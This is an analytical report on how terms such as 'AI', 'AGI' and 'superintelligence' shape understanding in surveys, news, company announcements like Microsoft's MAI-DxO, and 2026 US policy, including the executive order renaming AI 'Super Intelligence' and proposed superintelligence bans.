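Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. Of the respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23 of the 111 respondents (21%) knew the concept that well, so the difference amounts to about three people. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about one in ten of the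 people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

Researchers who know the term "AGI" may answer questions about it with different machines in mind. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of the field, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Some may have doubted that language models could ever control a body, and others that they could make original discoveries, but the percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these doubts.

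Field gave people a definition of the AI in question, which was AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. The result resembles the AAAI's, but this definition sets a much higher standard than one based on the median human. It also covers fewer subjects, so a machine could meet it and still be very bad at resolving personal disputes. Both surveys predate the models of 2026, so they are better evidence of what researchers believed then than of what they believe now.

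Definitions of "AI" also differ between professions. In a 2020 paper, Krafft and colleagues compared the definitions AI researchers preferred with those in policy documents. Researchers favoured definitions based on what a system technically does, which cover many programs already in use. Definitions in policy documents more often compared machines with human thinking or behaviour, which better fits hypothetical future machines. A spam filter clearly counts as AI under the first kind of definition, but its status under the second is doubtful. An official and an engineer could therefore misunderstand each other when discussing AI, even if neither mentions AGI.

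### Experiments that change the words

Surveys like these cannot show that a term caused a misunderstanding. People who know the term "AGI" differ from those who don't in education, work and reading habits, and any of these could affect their answers. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which word each person sees. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in other ways, so the word is the most likely explanation for any clear difference in their answers.

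*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 experiment with 2,000 American adults. Each person saw one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and selected the technologies they thought used it from a list of ten, including Google Search, Netflix recommendations and driverless cars. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* to the report, the term clearly affected answers for nine of the ten technologies, most of all for industrial robots, followed by Google Search. The exception was social robots that can interact with people, perhaps because a talking robot fits all four terms.

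People who saw "automation" selected about one more technology than those who saw "AI", while those who saw "machine learning" selected about as many as the "AI" group. So the public did not treat the four terms as synonyms, even before chatbots became popular. But some answers that look like ignorance were probably due to carelessness. A few people who saw "robotics" did not select the items with "robots" in their names, and those who rushed were more likely to make this mistake. Based on the appendix's figures, someone who finished the survey five minutes faster than the median of 13 minutes selected about 1.4 fewer technologies, a bigger difference than the one between "AI" and "automation".

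In another experiment in the same survey, people read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, and their agreement hardly depended on which version they saw. So the choice of word can change which machines people think of without changing how carefully they want them managed.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues studied names for systems that make decisions or help people make them. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, with no description of the system, and rated the system it referred to. The term affected their ratings of all six properties. The last column shows how much of the variation in ratings the term explained.

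| Property | Ratings for "artificial intelligence" | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Less familiar than "computer program", more familiar than "robot" | 44% |
| Tangibility | Harder to picture than "robot", easier than "algorithm" | 36% |
| Competence | More capable than "machine learning", "algorithm" or "automated system" | 18% |
| Controllability | Harder to control than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" | 14% |
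| Likeness to humans | More humanlike than most of the other terms | 14% |
| Complexity | More complex than "computer" or "automated system" | 11% |

People thought less of a system labelled "machine learning" than of one labelled "AI", which is odd because developers use machine learning to build most current AI. If "neural network" had the same effect, it would make a machine sound less able. But "neural" brings brains to mind, so the term might get higher ratings than "machine learning".

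The terms made no clear difference when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human". If so, a label matters more when people have little other information to base their judgment on.

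In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned Chris to maintain a piece of factory machinery. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Each person read one of six terms for the system, or read that a human manager had made the decision. Overall, people rated decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than the same decisions by "artificial intelligence". They also trusted the "algorithm", the "sophisticated statistical model" and the "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". The terms made no difference on a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just.

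The effect of a term could also depend on what the system was doing. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for fairness and trust when the system evaluated Chris's work, but the worst when it assigned him a task.

The experiment partly repeated an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager who assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms, participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager. They conclude that a researcher's choice of word can decide whether a study confirms an earlier one. This is plausible, but "algorithm" was one of the four terms that gave a different result from Lee's, so something other than the word must also have changed. Two terms also may not differ significantly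 from each other, even when the result for one is statistically significant and the result for the other just misses significance.

The participants in these experiments, most of whom lived in Britain, took part before the release of ChatGPT made AI a household subject. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies. In the late-2024 AIMS wave, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one, and the answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. A ban on developing sentient AI had the support of 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the nationally representative sample. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between terms within Langer's experiments, but the effects could be larger or smaller in the general public.

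### Two descriptions of human-level AI

Wording also affects experts' forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It randomly assigned some to forecast when machines working without help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others to forecast when every occupation could be fully automated. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

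The gap of 69 years is hard to justify logically. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks people can do are not part of anyone's job.

The two questions probably brought different things to mind, perhaps a list of problems to solve for "every task" and nurses, judges and priests for "every occupation". Researchers may also have considered whether society would accept a machine in those roles, although the question was only whether one could do the work. Because the two descriptions differ in several words, the experiment cannot show which words affected the answers.

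The dates are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023. But the large gap between them is still a reason to be cautious about claims that experts expect AGI by a certain year. Neither question used the term "AGI", but many people would accept either description as a definition of it, so a journalist could have reported the same survey as evidence that AGI was 24 years away or that it was 93 years away.

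### Has anyone tested the five terms?

None of these experiments compared the terms narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence, neural networks or friendly AI. Langer's ten terms and Zhang and Dafoe's four include none of them, and AI Impacts compared two descriptions without naming either. The AIMS survey used "AGI" and "superintelligence", but the same people answered questions about both instead of each being randomly assigned one term. It isn't clear whether anyone has run an experiment on the five terms.

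Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could ask one group when the first "artificial general intelligence" will exist and another when the first "human-level AI" will, and give half of each group a definition. If the AGI group gave much earlier dates than the other group, but only among people without a definition, that would be good evidence that the name misleads people about how capable an AGI is. The researchers would also have to count "never" answers.

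The other terms would need different questions. Researchers could test "neural network" by describing the same spam filter to everyone, calling it a "neural network" for some people and a "computer program" for others, and asking what else it could probably do. They could test "friendly AI" by asking one group whether a "friendly" AI might ever be rude and another group whether an "aligned" AI might.

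## How news media and companies use the terms

Changing one word in a survey can change which machines people think of. Outside surveys, most people come across the terms in news reports, films and company announcements, which seldom define them.

### Strong and weak stories about AI

*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) uses John Searle's labels to sort what people say about AI. A strong AI narrative describes machines as having humanlike or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness. A weak AI narrative describes what an existing system does in a limited field and how it affects people. Both kinds occur in fiction and in news. Steven Soderbergh's 2022 thriller *Kimi* is a weak AI narrative because it is about a voice assistant, a product many people already own.

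One of their examples is LaMDA, a Google language model that the engineer Blake Lemoine tested in 2022. Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient, and compared it to "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics". Google's management dismissed the claim, he went public, and Google fired him. He had not said that LaMDA had general intelligence in the usual sense, which concerns breadth of ability rather than feelings, but the mainstream press began to debate whether language models were turning into general AI.

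Sorting stories into strong and weak would not show this change, because conscious, general and superhuman machines all count as strong. Some recent news is also hard to classify. A report that a language model has helped prove a new theorem about prime numbers describes an existing system, which suggests a weak narrative, but very few people could help prove such a theorem.

Bory and colleagues see a "clear unbalance" in favour of strong narratives about language models, but they analysed no data. Their examples show that strong narratives reach the mainstream press, but not how often. Barancová and Sileno, in *mapping weak and strong AI narratives at the EU level*, set out to apply that distinction to what EU institutions say about AI, which could test it on policy debates but not on news.

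*We're talking about AI all wrong* (Sanguinetti, 2026) reports that many studies have found humanlike "assistants" and artificial brains to be among the main ways of representing AI. These findings concern images and metaphors, and provide little evidence about the five terms. It isn't clear whether anyone has counted how often news outlets used "AGI" or "superintelligence" in 2025 and 2026. A useful count would also record whether each article defined the term and whether the term referred to a product or a prediction.

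Without such counts, most of the evidence on how public language confuses people comes from single cases and critics' readings of texts. It suggests at least four ways this confusion arises.

### One word for products and predictions

The word "AI" can refer to a spam filter or to a machine that might one day outthink humanity. *AI Narrative Breakdown* uses "Zeitgeist AI" for an even looser sense that covers apps, statistics, robots and digital technology in general. It quotes a 2022 German report on public administration, which found that officials often described projects as AI-based when the projects used conventional software.

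Sweeping claims about AI stretch the term further. A draft report from a European Parliament committee suggested adding AI to the four classical elements as a "fifth element". Bory and colleagues argue that policy debates often begin with such claims, while the rules that follow deal with particular systems and uses. A reader who sees only the opening claims might think that legislators are regulating something like a force of nature.

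The same ambiguity affects how people judge products. Some critics count it as a failure that ChatGPT falls short of human intelligence. Bory and colleagues point out that this is a failure only if ChatGPT was supposed to equal a human mind. Someone who wanted help with a letter could reasonably call ChatGPT a success.

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe what can happen when a public service buys "AI". An American emergency call centre had introduced software that translates text messages to 911 from 55 languages. A local news report said that fear of language barriers "may soon be a thing of the past". Two of the researchers visited the centre with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali, and both colleagues had trouble using the service in their own languages:

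- **Arabic.** The system was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages.
- **Nepali.** The system recognised only the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet.

The staff had received no data on how well the software worked, and no one told people who texted the centre that a machine was translating. Court and colleagues argue that using "AI" as a catchall makes people think all such systems have the same abilities and problems. A buyer who has seen a chatbot write fluent Arabic might not think to ask which kind of Arabic another product can read.

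The case shows that the buyers lacked important information, but not that the word "AI" was to blame. They might have bought the same software under the name "machine translation", especially if they believed, as many people do, that translating just means replacing words. Court and colleagues also use the term "AGI" loosely, describing it as "a markedly superhuman ability", although most definitions require only that a machine equal people.

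### Film characters as the picture of general AI

No machine is universally accepted as an AGI, so pictures of AGI come from films. *AI Narrative Breakdown* suggests that people still discuss AGI partly because such machines are central to science fiction. Its examples include HAL 9000 in *2001*, Samantha in *Her*, C-3PO in *Star Wars* and the robot woman in *Metropolis* (1927).

These characters combine qualities that the five terms are used to describe separately. HAL runs a spaceship, chats with the crew, says it is afraid and kills people, so an audience sees breadth, great ability, apparent feelings and bad aims in one machine. Screenwriters have good reason to combine them, since a villain that planned brilliantly but wanted nothing would be dull. But someone who learned about general AI from HAL might expect a real one to have feelings, or might dismiss the idea as fantasy because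 today's chatbots don't seem to have any.

There is some evidence that these images affect how people write about real machines. Bory and colleagues cite research by Christoph Ernst, who connects a 2013 change in American military policy, towards weapons that carry out missions autonomously, with ideas from the *Terminator* and *Alien* films. The parallel is suggestive, but officials could have reached the same policy by thinking about drones that lose radio contact. Few of the Americans in Pew's survey thought first of robots or science fiction, which is also a sign that films play a modest role. Films may matter more when people hear "AGI" or "superintelligence", because they have no familiar product to picture.

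### Names that promise an ability

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to create. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND, both readers and the programmer may assume that it understands something. McDermott suggested giving it a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it had to do with understanding. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program from the 1950s whose name implied generality decades before anyone coined the term "artificial general intelligence".

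Engineering terms can also mislead people when they enter ordinary speech. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown*, engineers first called machines "autonomous" to distinguish them from conveyor belts and assembly robots, whose every step was fixed in advance. An autonomous machine had more freedom in how it reached a goal people had set. In everyday English, the word suggests a being that governs itself. A driverless taxi is autonomous in the engineers' sense because it controls its own braking, but the passenger still chooses the destination.

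Some vivid names pass McDermott's test. "Spam filter" describes what the program does, and anyone can check whether it filters spam. "Understanding" and "superintelligence" are riskier because people disagree about what would count as either.

### Abilities that stop counting as AI

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it, which is known as the AI effect. *AI Narrative Breakdown* notes that the milestones for AGI have regularly shifted, from beating the world chess champion to generating text. If each success stops counting as AI, narrow AI comes to seem like ordinary software, and "AI" comes to mean only speculative machines that can do what current ones can't.

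Moving a milestone can be fair. Many people once expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that fast search and hand-tuned rules were enough, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. It would be less reasonable to reject a test result only because a machine had passed.

The AI effect and the looser usage in the German report blur the boundary of narrow AI in opposite ways. In the late 1990s, companies built AI techniques into many products without giving the field much credit, so things that belong in narrow AI were left out. Today a company may call conventional software AI because the label sounds modern, which brings in things that don't belong.

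### "Superintelligence" in company names and announcements

Some companies now use "superintelligence" for what they are trying to build. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Both names imply that superintelligence is a practical engineering goal, which not everyone accepts. They don't imply that either organisation has built one. "Safe Superintelligence" also combines a level of ability with a promise about effects, much as "friendly AI" did.

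In November 2025, IBTimes UK reported that Microsoft had formed an MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team. The company said it was pursuing a "humanist superintelligence" with defined specialities, such as medicine, rather than vague general-purpose AI. Microsoft's version keeps the very high performance in Bostrom's definition but gives up much of the breadth.

On earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX replaced "AI" with "superintelligence", according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. If the new word refers to the same products and research, it implies more advanced technology even though the technology has not changed.

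### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft announced the results of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system scored far higher than physicians on difficult simulated cases. It is a good test of the word "superintelligence" because it performs impressively, but only in a limited field.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how an earlier version of the test worked. They took 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each into a sequence of decisions:

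1. The physician or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences, such as a patient's age, symptoms and first test results.
2. They can ask questions or order specific tests. A language model with access to the whole case, the "gatekeeper", reveals only what they ask for. If the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the other facts.
3. They commit to one diagnosis.
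4. Another language model compares it with the published answer on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.

This is harder than a multiple-choice exam, in which someone has already chosen the relevant facts. To check the simulation, physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

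MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and "Dr. Checklist" looks for inconsistencies. McDermott might have objected to the title "Dr.", since the five doctors are sets of instructions for one program, but the rest of each name describes a job.

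DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts an example from the published study. A patient kept falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth that fell out. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve problems and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to a past stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

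The 2026 results come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026):

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references; 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians' working conditions affect the comparison. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the earlier study because its 21 physicians couldn't consult textbooks or colleagues. The new study answers part of that criticism by giving physicians access to references, which raised their score on the complex cases by 14 percentage points. But they still worked alone. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult in hospitals, and none took part in the study.

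The gap was smaller in the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday medicine, but it was still large, at 33 points instead of 47. The simulation could not show whether patients would recover faster or live longer. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

### Does the result fit the word?

Whether MAI-DxO counts as a superintelligence depends on which definition one uses:

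| Definition | What it requires | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's | Much better than the best humans in nearly all fields | Not met, because the study tested only diagnosis |
| "Domain-specific" superintelligence | Better than humans in one field | Possible for diagnosis, but untested against specialists |
| Superhuman narrow AI on Google DeepMind's grid | Better than all humans at the task | Unknown, because physicians' average scores don't show how the best of them would do |

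Medicine includes surgery, treatment and explaining bad news as well as diagnosis, so a system that only diagnosed could at most be a diagnostic superintelligence rather than a medical one.

Microsoft argues that a human doctor usually has to choose between knowing a little about many branches of medicine and knowing one in depth, but "AI doesn't face the trade-off" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*). A system with a specialist's depth in every branch would surpass any single doctor, and that ability would deserve a name. But hospitals already combine breadth and depth by putting specialists in a team, which makes the missing comparison more important.

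MAI-DxO also complicates the distinction between narrow and general AI. Its purpose is narrow, but its main component is a general-purpose language model. Nori and colleagues published separate results for the models and the panel in 2025:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
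| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 points, while adding the panel to o3 added at most another seven. The panel's clearest benefit was that it could match o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the newer study, where much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The term "medical superintelligence" thus makes a general model's ability sound like a specialised medical invention, although Microsoft's panel did improve on the model alone.

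Not all news outlets adopted Microsoft's term "superintelligence". Reuters called the system an "AI tool" in its headline, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), EconoTimes chose "AI Diagnostic System", and DoNews wrote of an "AI doctor". A Korean report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), uses "medical diagnosis tool" in its headline and attributes "medical superintelligence" to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. These few headlines can't represent the world's press, but they show that journalists can report a company's result without repeating its label.

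### Reasons for the word, and suspicions about it

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) gives growing demand for healthcare and rising costs as reasons for Microsoft to build the system. Dominic King, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch in 2026 that the biggest problem was the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. These are good reasons to want a cheap, accurate diagnostic tool, but they don't support calling it "superintelligence". Of the company's reasons discussed here, only the argument about range and depth bears on that word.

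Critics suspect that the term "superintelligence" is marketing. The *Tom's Guide* opinion piece argues that calling something "super" doesn't make it so and that readers should expect evidence before accepting the label. Critics had already raised similar doubts about the term "artificial intelligence". *AI is my big, strong friend* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the scholar Kate Crawford's observation that the term "is used more in marketing than by researchers", who more often write "machine learning".

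Microsoft's use of "superintelligence" varied with the audience, which is some evidence for this view. King and Nori's post announced the 2025 results to the public as a path to "medical superintelligence". The research paper on the same system, which they also co-wrote, has the plainer phrase "language models" in its title, and "superintelligence" doesn't appear in the title or abstract.

That doesn't establish why the wording differs. Scientists usually write more cautiously in a paper than in a blog post, even when they have nothing to sell, and Microsoft's leaders may sincerely believe that they are on the way to superintelligence. Their literal claims are also more modest than the label. GeekWire reported that Suleyman wrote in 2025 of "a big step towards medical superintelligence", and he called the 2026 result an important step in the same direction. The words "path", "step" and "building"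 all imply that the company hasn't achieved superintelligence yet.

But such phrases are hard to prove wrong, because almost any improvement is a step towards something. Microsoft could make the claim testable by naming a threshold in advance, such as outscoring teams of specialists on new cases in every major branch of medicine. If it missed the threshold and stopped using the word, that would be evidence that it had used "superintelligence" to describe results and not only to sell them.

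## What happens when a law or contract depends on the terms

Readers can decide for themselves what to make of a company's claim that its product is a step towards superintelligence. When a law or contract uses such a term, a court, an agency or a business partner may have to decide whether it covers a particular machine. Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, while two members of Congress have been trying to ban superintelligence.

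### How the US government renamed AI

In September 2026 President Donald Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to vote on a new name for AI. "Superior intelligence" won at least one poll, according to *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). In another poll, which drew over 50,000 votes, "super intelligence" beat it with 65%, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that all US documents would say "super intelligence" from then on.

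On 29 September, a week after the speech, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording.

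The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit a new legal definition of "super intelligence" for Congress to consider, along with any changes to the laws that now refer to AI. Kratsios does not appear to have published a definition by the deadline of 28 November, though he could have submitted one privately. A Newsweek report of 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), still gave the temporary definition from the order.

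### A new name with the old definition

For now, the order defines Super Intelligence the same way federal law defines artificial intelligence. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives people have set by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. It adds that such systems perceive their environment, use automated analysis to turn their perceptions into models, and use the models to work out options.

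A spam filter easily fits this description because it examines a message, predicts whether it is junk and, if so, moves it to another folder. A chess program that loses to beginners also fits, since the provision doesn't require a system to be good at its task or to do more than one. A simple thermostat makes decisions that affect a real environment too, but it probably falls outside the definition because it doesn't build a model of anything.

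An earlier Trump order, printed in January (Federal Register, 2025), used the same provision to define "artificial intelligence", so the two terms cover the same machines. Popular introductions reserve "superintelligence" for the highest level of ability, but in federal usage it now includes every level.

The definition might fit a real superintelligence less well than it fits a spam filter, because it refers to "human-defined objectives" and some of the machines that worry researchers would choose their own. A court would probably still include such a machine, since people would have given it some objective when they built it. But Congress wrote the provision to describe ordinary software, and nobody adapted it when the name changed.

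Spelling is little help in telling the two terms apart. Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one lower-case word, while the order uses two capitalised words. A careful reader could notice this on a page, but nobody can hear it in a speech.

### The reasons for the change

The White House gave two main reasons for the new name. It said in its fact sheet that "artificial intelligence" implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, and in the order that today's leading systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term.

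Trump's complaint about "artificial" has some basis in ordinary English. Artificial light is real light, but artificial flowers are not real flowers, so the adjective leaves open whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence. The historical claim is weaker. Current systems have surpassed anything the Dartmouth group of 1955 could build, but they have not surpassed its hope of simulating every feature of intelligence in a machine.

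The order also renames all AI systems for reasons that apply only to the best ones. A model that helps to prove new theorems about prime numbers may deserve a grander name than "artificial intelligence", but that is no reason to give the same name to software that sorts a federal agency's post. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) mentions experts who consider the new term "more aspirational than accurate". Under the order's definition, calling a system SI makes no claim about its ability, although the White House's reasons and the ordinary meaning of "super" both imply one that could be inaccurate.

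It isn't clear whether Trump meant superintelligence in the established sense. Walker asked the White House, which did not immediately answer. On 4 December Trump came closer to that sense when he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that".

### California and Congress

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an executive order under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". Giella writes that this directly contradicts Trump's order, but officials can obey both, since each order covers only its own government's agencies. A company that deals with both governments, however, will have to use two names for the same software.

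Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, warns privacy and compliance staff about that problem. Vendor questionnaires, internal policies and state laws will still use the term "AI" while federal documents use "SI". Suppose a federal agency asks a small supplier whether its product contains "super intelligence". The supplier uses a simple program to predict late deliveries, has read that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and answers no. Under the order's definition, the correct answer is yes. A glossary on the form would have prevented this honest mistake.

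Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected to the breadth of the new term. In a post on X on 1 December, he guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was referring to an advanced language model "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". His version restores a threshold, but "close to" makes it imprecise. Members who believe that the best current models are nearly superintelligent could use the term for them straight away, while others might wait for decades.

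Congress doesn't have to follow the order, because a president cannot change the wording of statutes alone. If Congress adopts the new term but copies the old definition, little will change. If it instead sets a high standard and replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout existing laws, programmes that now cover all AI might cover only the most advanced kind. Wiley lists several laws that could need amending, including the one that authorises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work on AI standards. Hospitals and banks rely on such standards for systems that are not superhuman.

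### Mixed usage in federal agencies

On 8 October Trump wrote that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, reported that his White House was still using the term.

Two months later Giella found that officials were mostly complying but that both terms were still on important departments' websites. The State Department called Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the international AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Six of the 12 projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names, including a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for studying what lies underground.

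The web pages are better evidence of incomplete compliance than of the confusion described in Newsweek's headline. An official who uses both terms on one page may know that they mean the same thing. Scientists may also have named their projects before the order, and changing a project's name takes more than editing a website. NIST announced that it was still updating its communications.

The order's definition and the usual one cover different machines, so even this single case shows that the term is ambiguous and how that could cause trouble. It doesn't show how many people have misunderstood the new term, or whether they would have understood the old one any better. Trump's poll doesn't show that either, because his followers chose to take part and voted on which name they liked.

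Public comments, which federal agencies often invite on proposed rules, would be more revealing. Researchers could compare comments on rules about "SI" with earlier comments on similar rules about "AI". If the newer comments discussed superhuman machines more often when a rule concerned something like software that screens job applications, that would be evidence that the name had misled people. The researchers would have to allow for the general increase in public worry about superintelligence during 2026.

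### What would a ban on superintelligence ban?

On 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Trump had just promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". The two sides disagree about policy, but part of their argument comes from using the term differently, since Trump's use of it covers much software that Sanders and Casar do not want to ban. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hoped the technology would lead to "medical breakthroughs".

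The federal government now uses "super intelligence" so broadly that a ban on it would outlaw spam filters and film recommendations. Courts are unlikely to read the bill that way, because the bill has its own definition and the executive order doesn't apply to statutes. Voters are more likely to be misled. Someone who hears that the Department of Energy is funding Super Intelligence for science, and then that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, could easily conclude that he wants to shut down the department's research.

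The bill's definition is also broader than its name suggests. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A machine that only matches people would be an AGI by most definitions, so the bill would permanently ban AGI as well as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both describe it as a ban on AI that "exceeds" human cognition.

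The best-known earlier proposal for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, set a much higher standard. It called for a prohibition on AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Thousands of people signed it, including well-known AI researchers. Another bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced AI to a federal testing programme. Its definition falls between the other two.

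| Text | Range of tasks | Standard of performance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order (2026) | Any | None | Federal agencies use a new name |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better than all humans | A prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
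| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | Most domains or tasks | At least equal to humans, with long periods of independent operation and a possible ability to change itself and escape control | Federal testing, and advice to Congress on further regulation |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | A broad range of domains or tasks | At least equal to humans; or, as a separate test, able to disempower humanity | A permanent ban |

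The statement's definition is close to Bostrom's and clearly excludes a large language model assistant of late 2026, which still does some ordinary tasks badly. Sanders and Casar's definition might include it. The assistant already equals or surpasses most people at writing, programming, mathematics and many other tasks, and a prosecutor could call that a broad range. A defence lawyer could reply that "human cognitive performance" means the performance of skilled professionals, or that the assistant's weaknesses disqualify it. The summary doesn't specify which humans to compare it with or how many tasks make a broad range, and researchers disagree about the same questions when they discuss AGI.

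These questions would matter because violating the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The sponsors could make that less likely by specifying a set of tasks and which humans to compare a system against, or by letting the department publish a list of prohibited systems.

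The bill could also affect the medical research that Casar wants to protect. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO works in one field, so the system itself would probably be legal, but its main component is a general-purpose language model. If that model matched people across a broad range of tasks, it would be banned, and MAI-DxO would lose the component that does most of the diagnosing.

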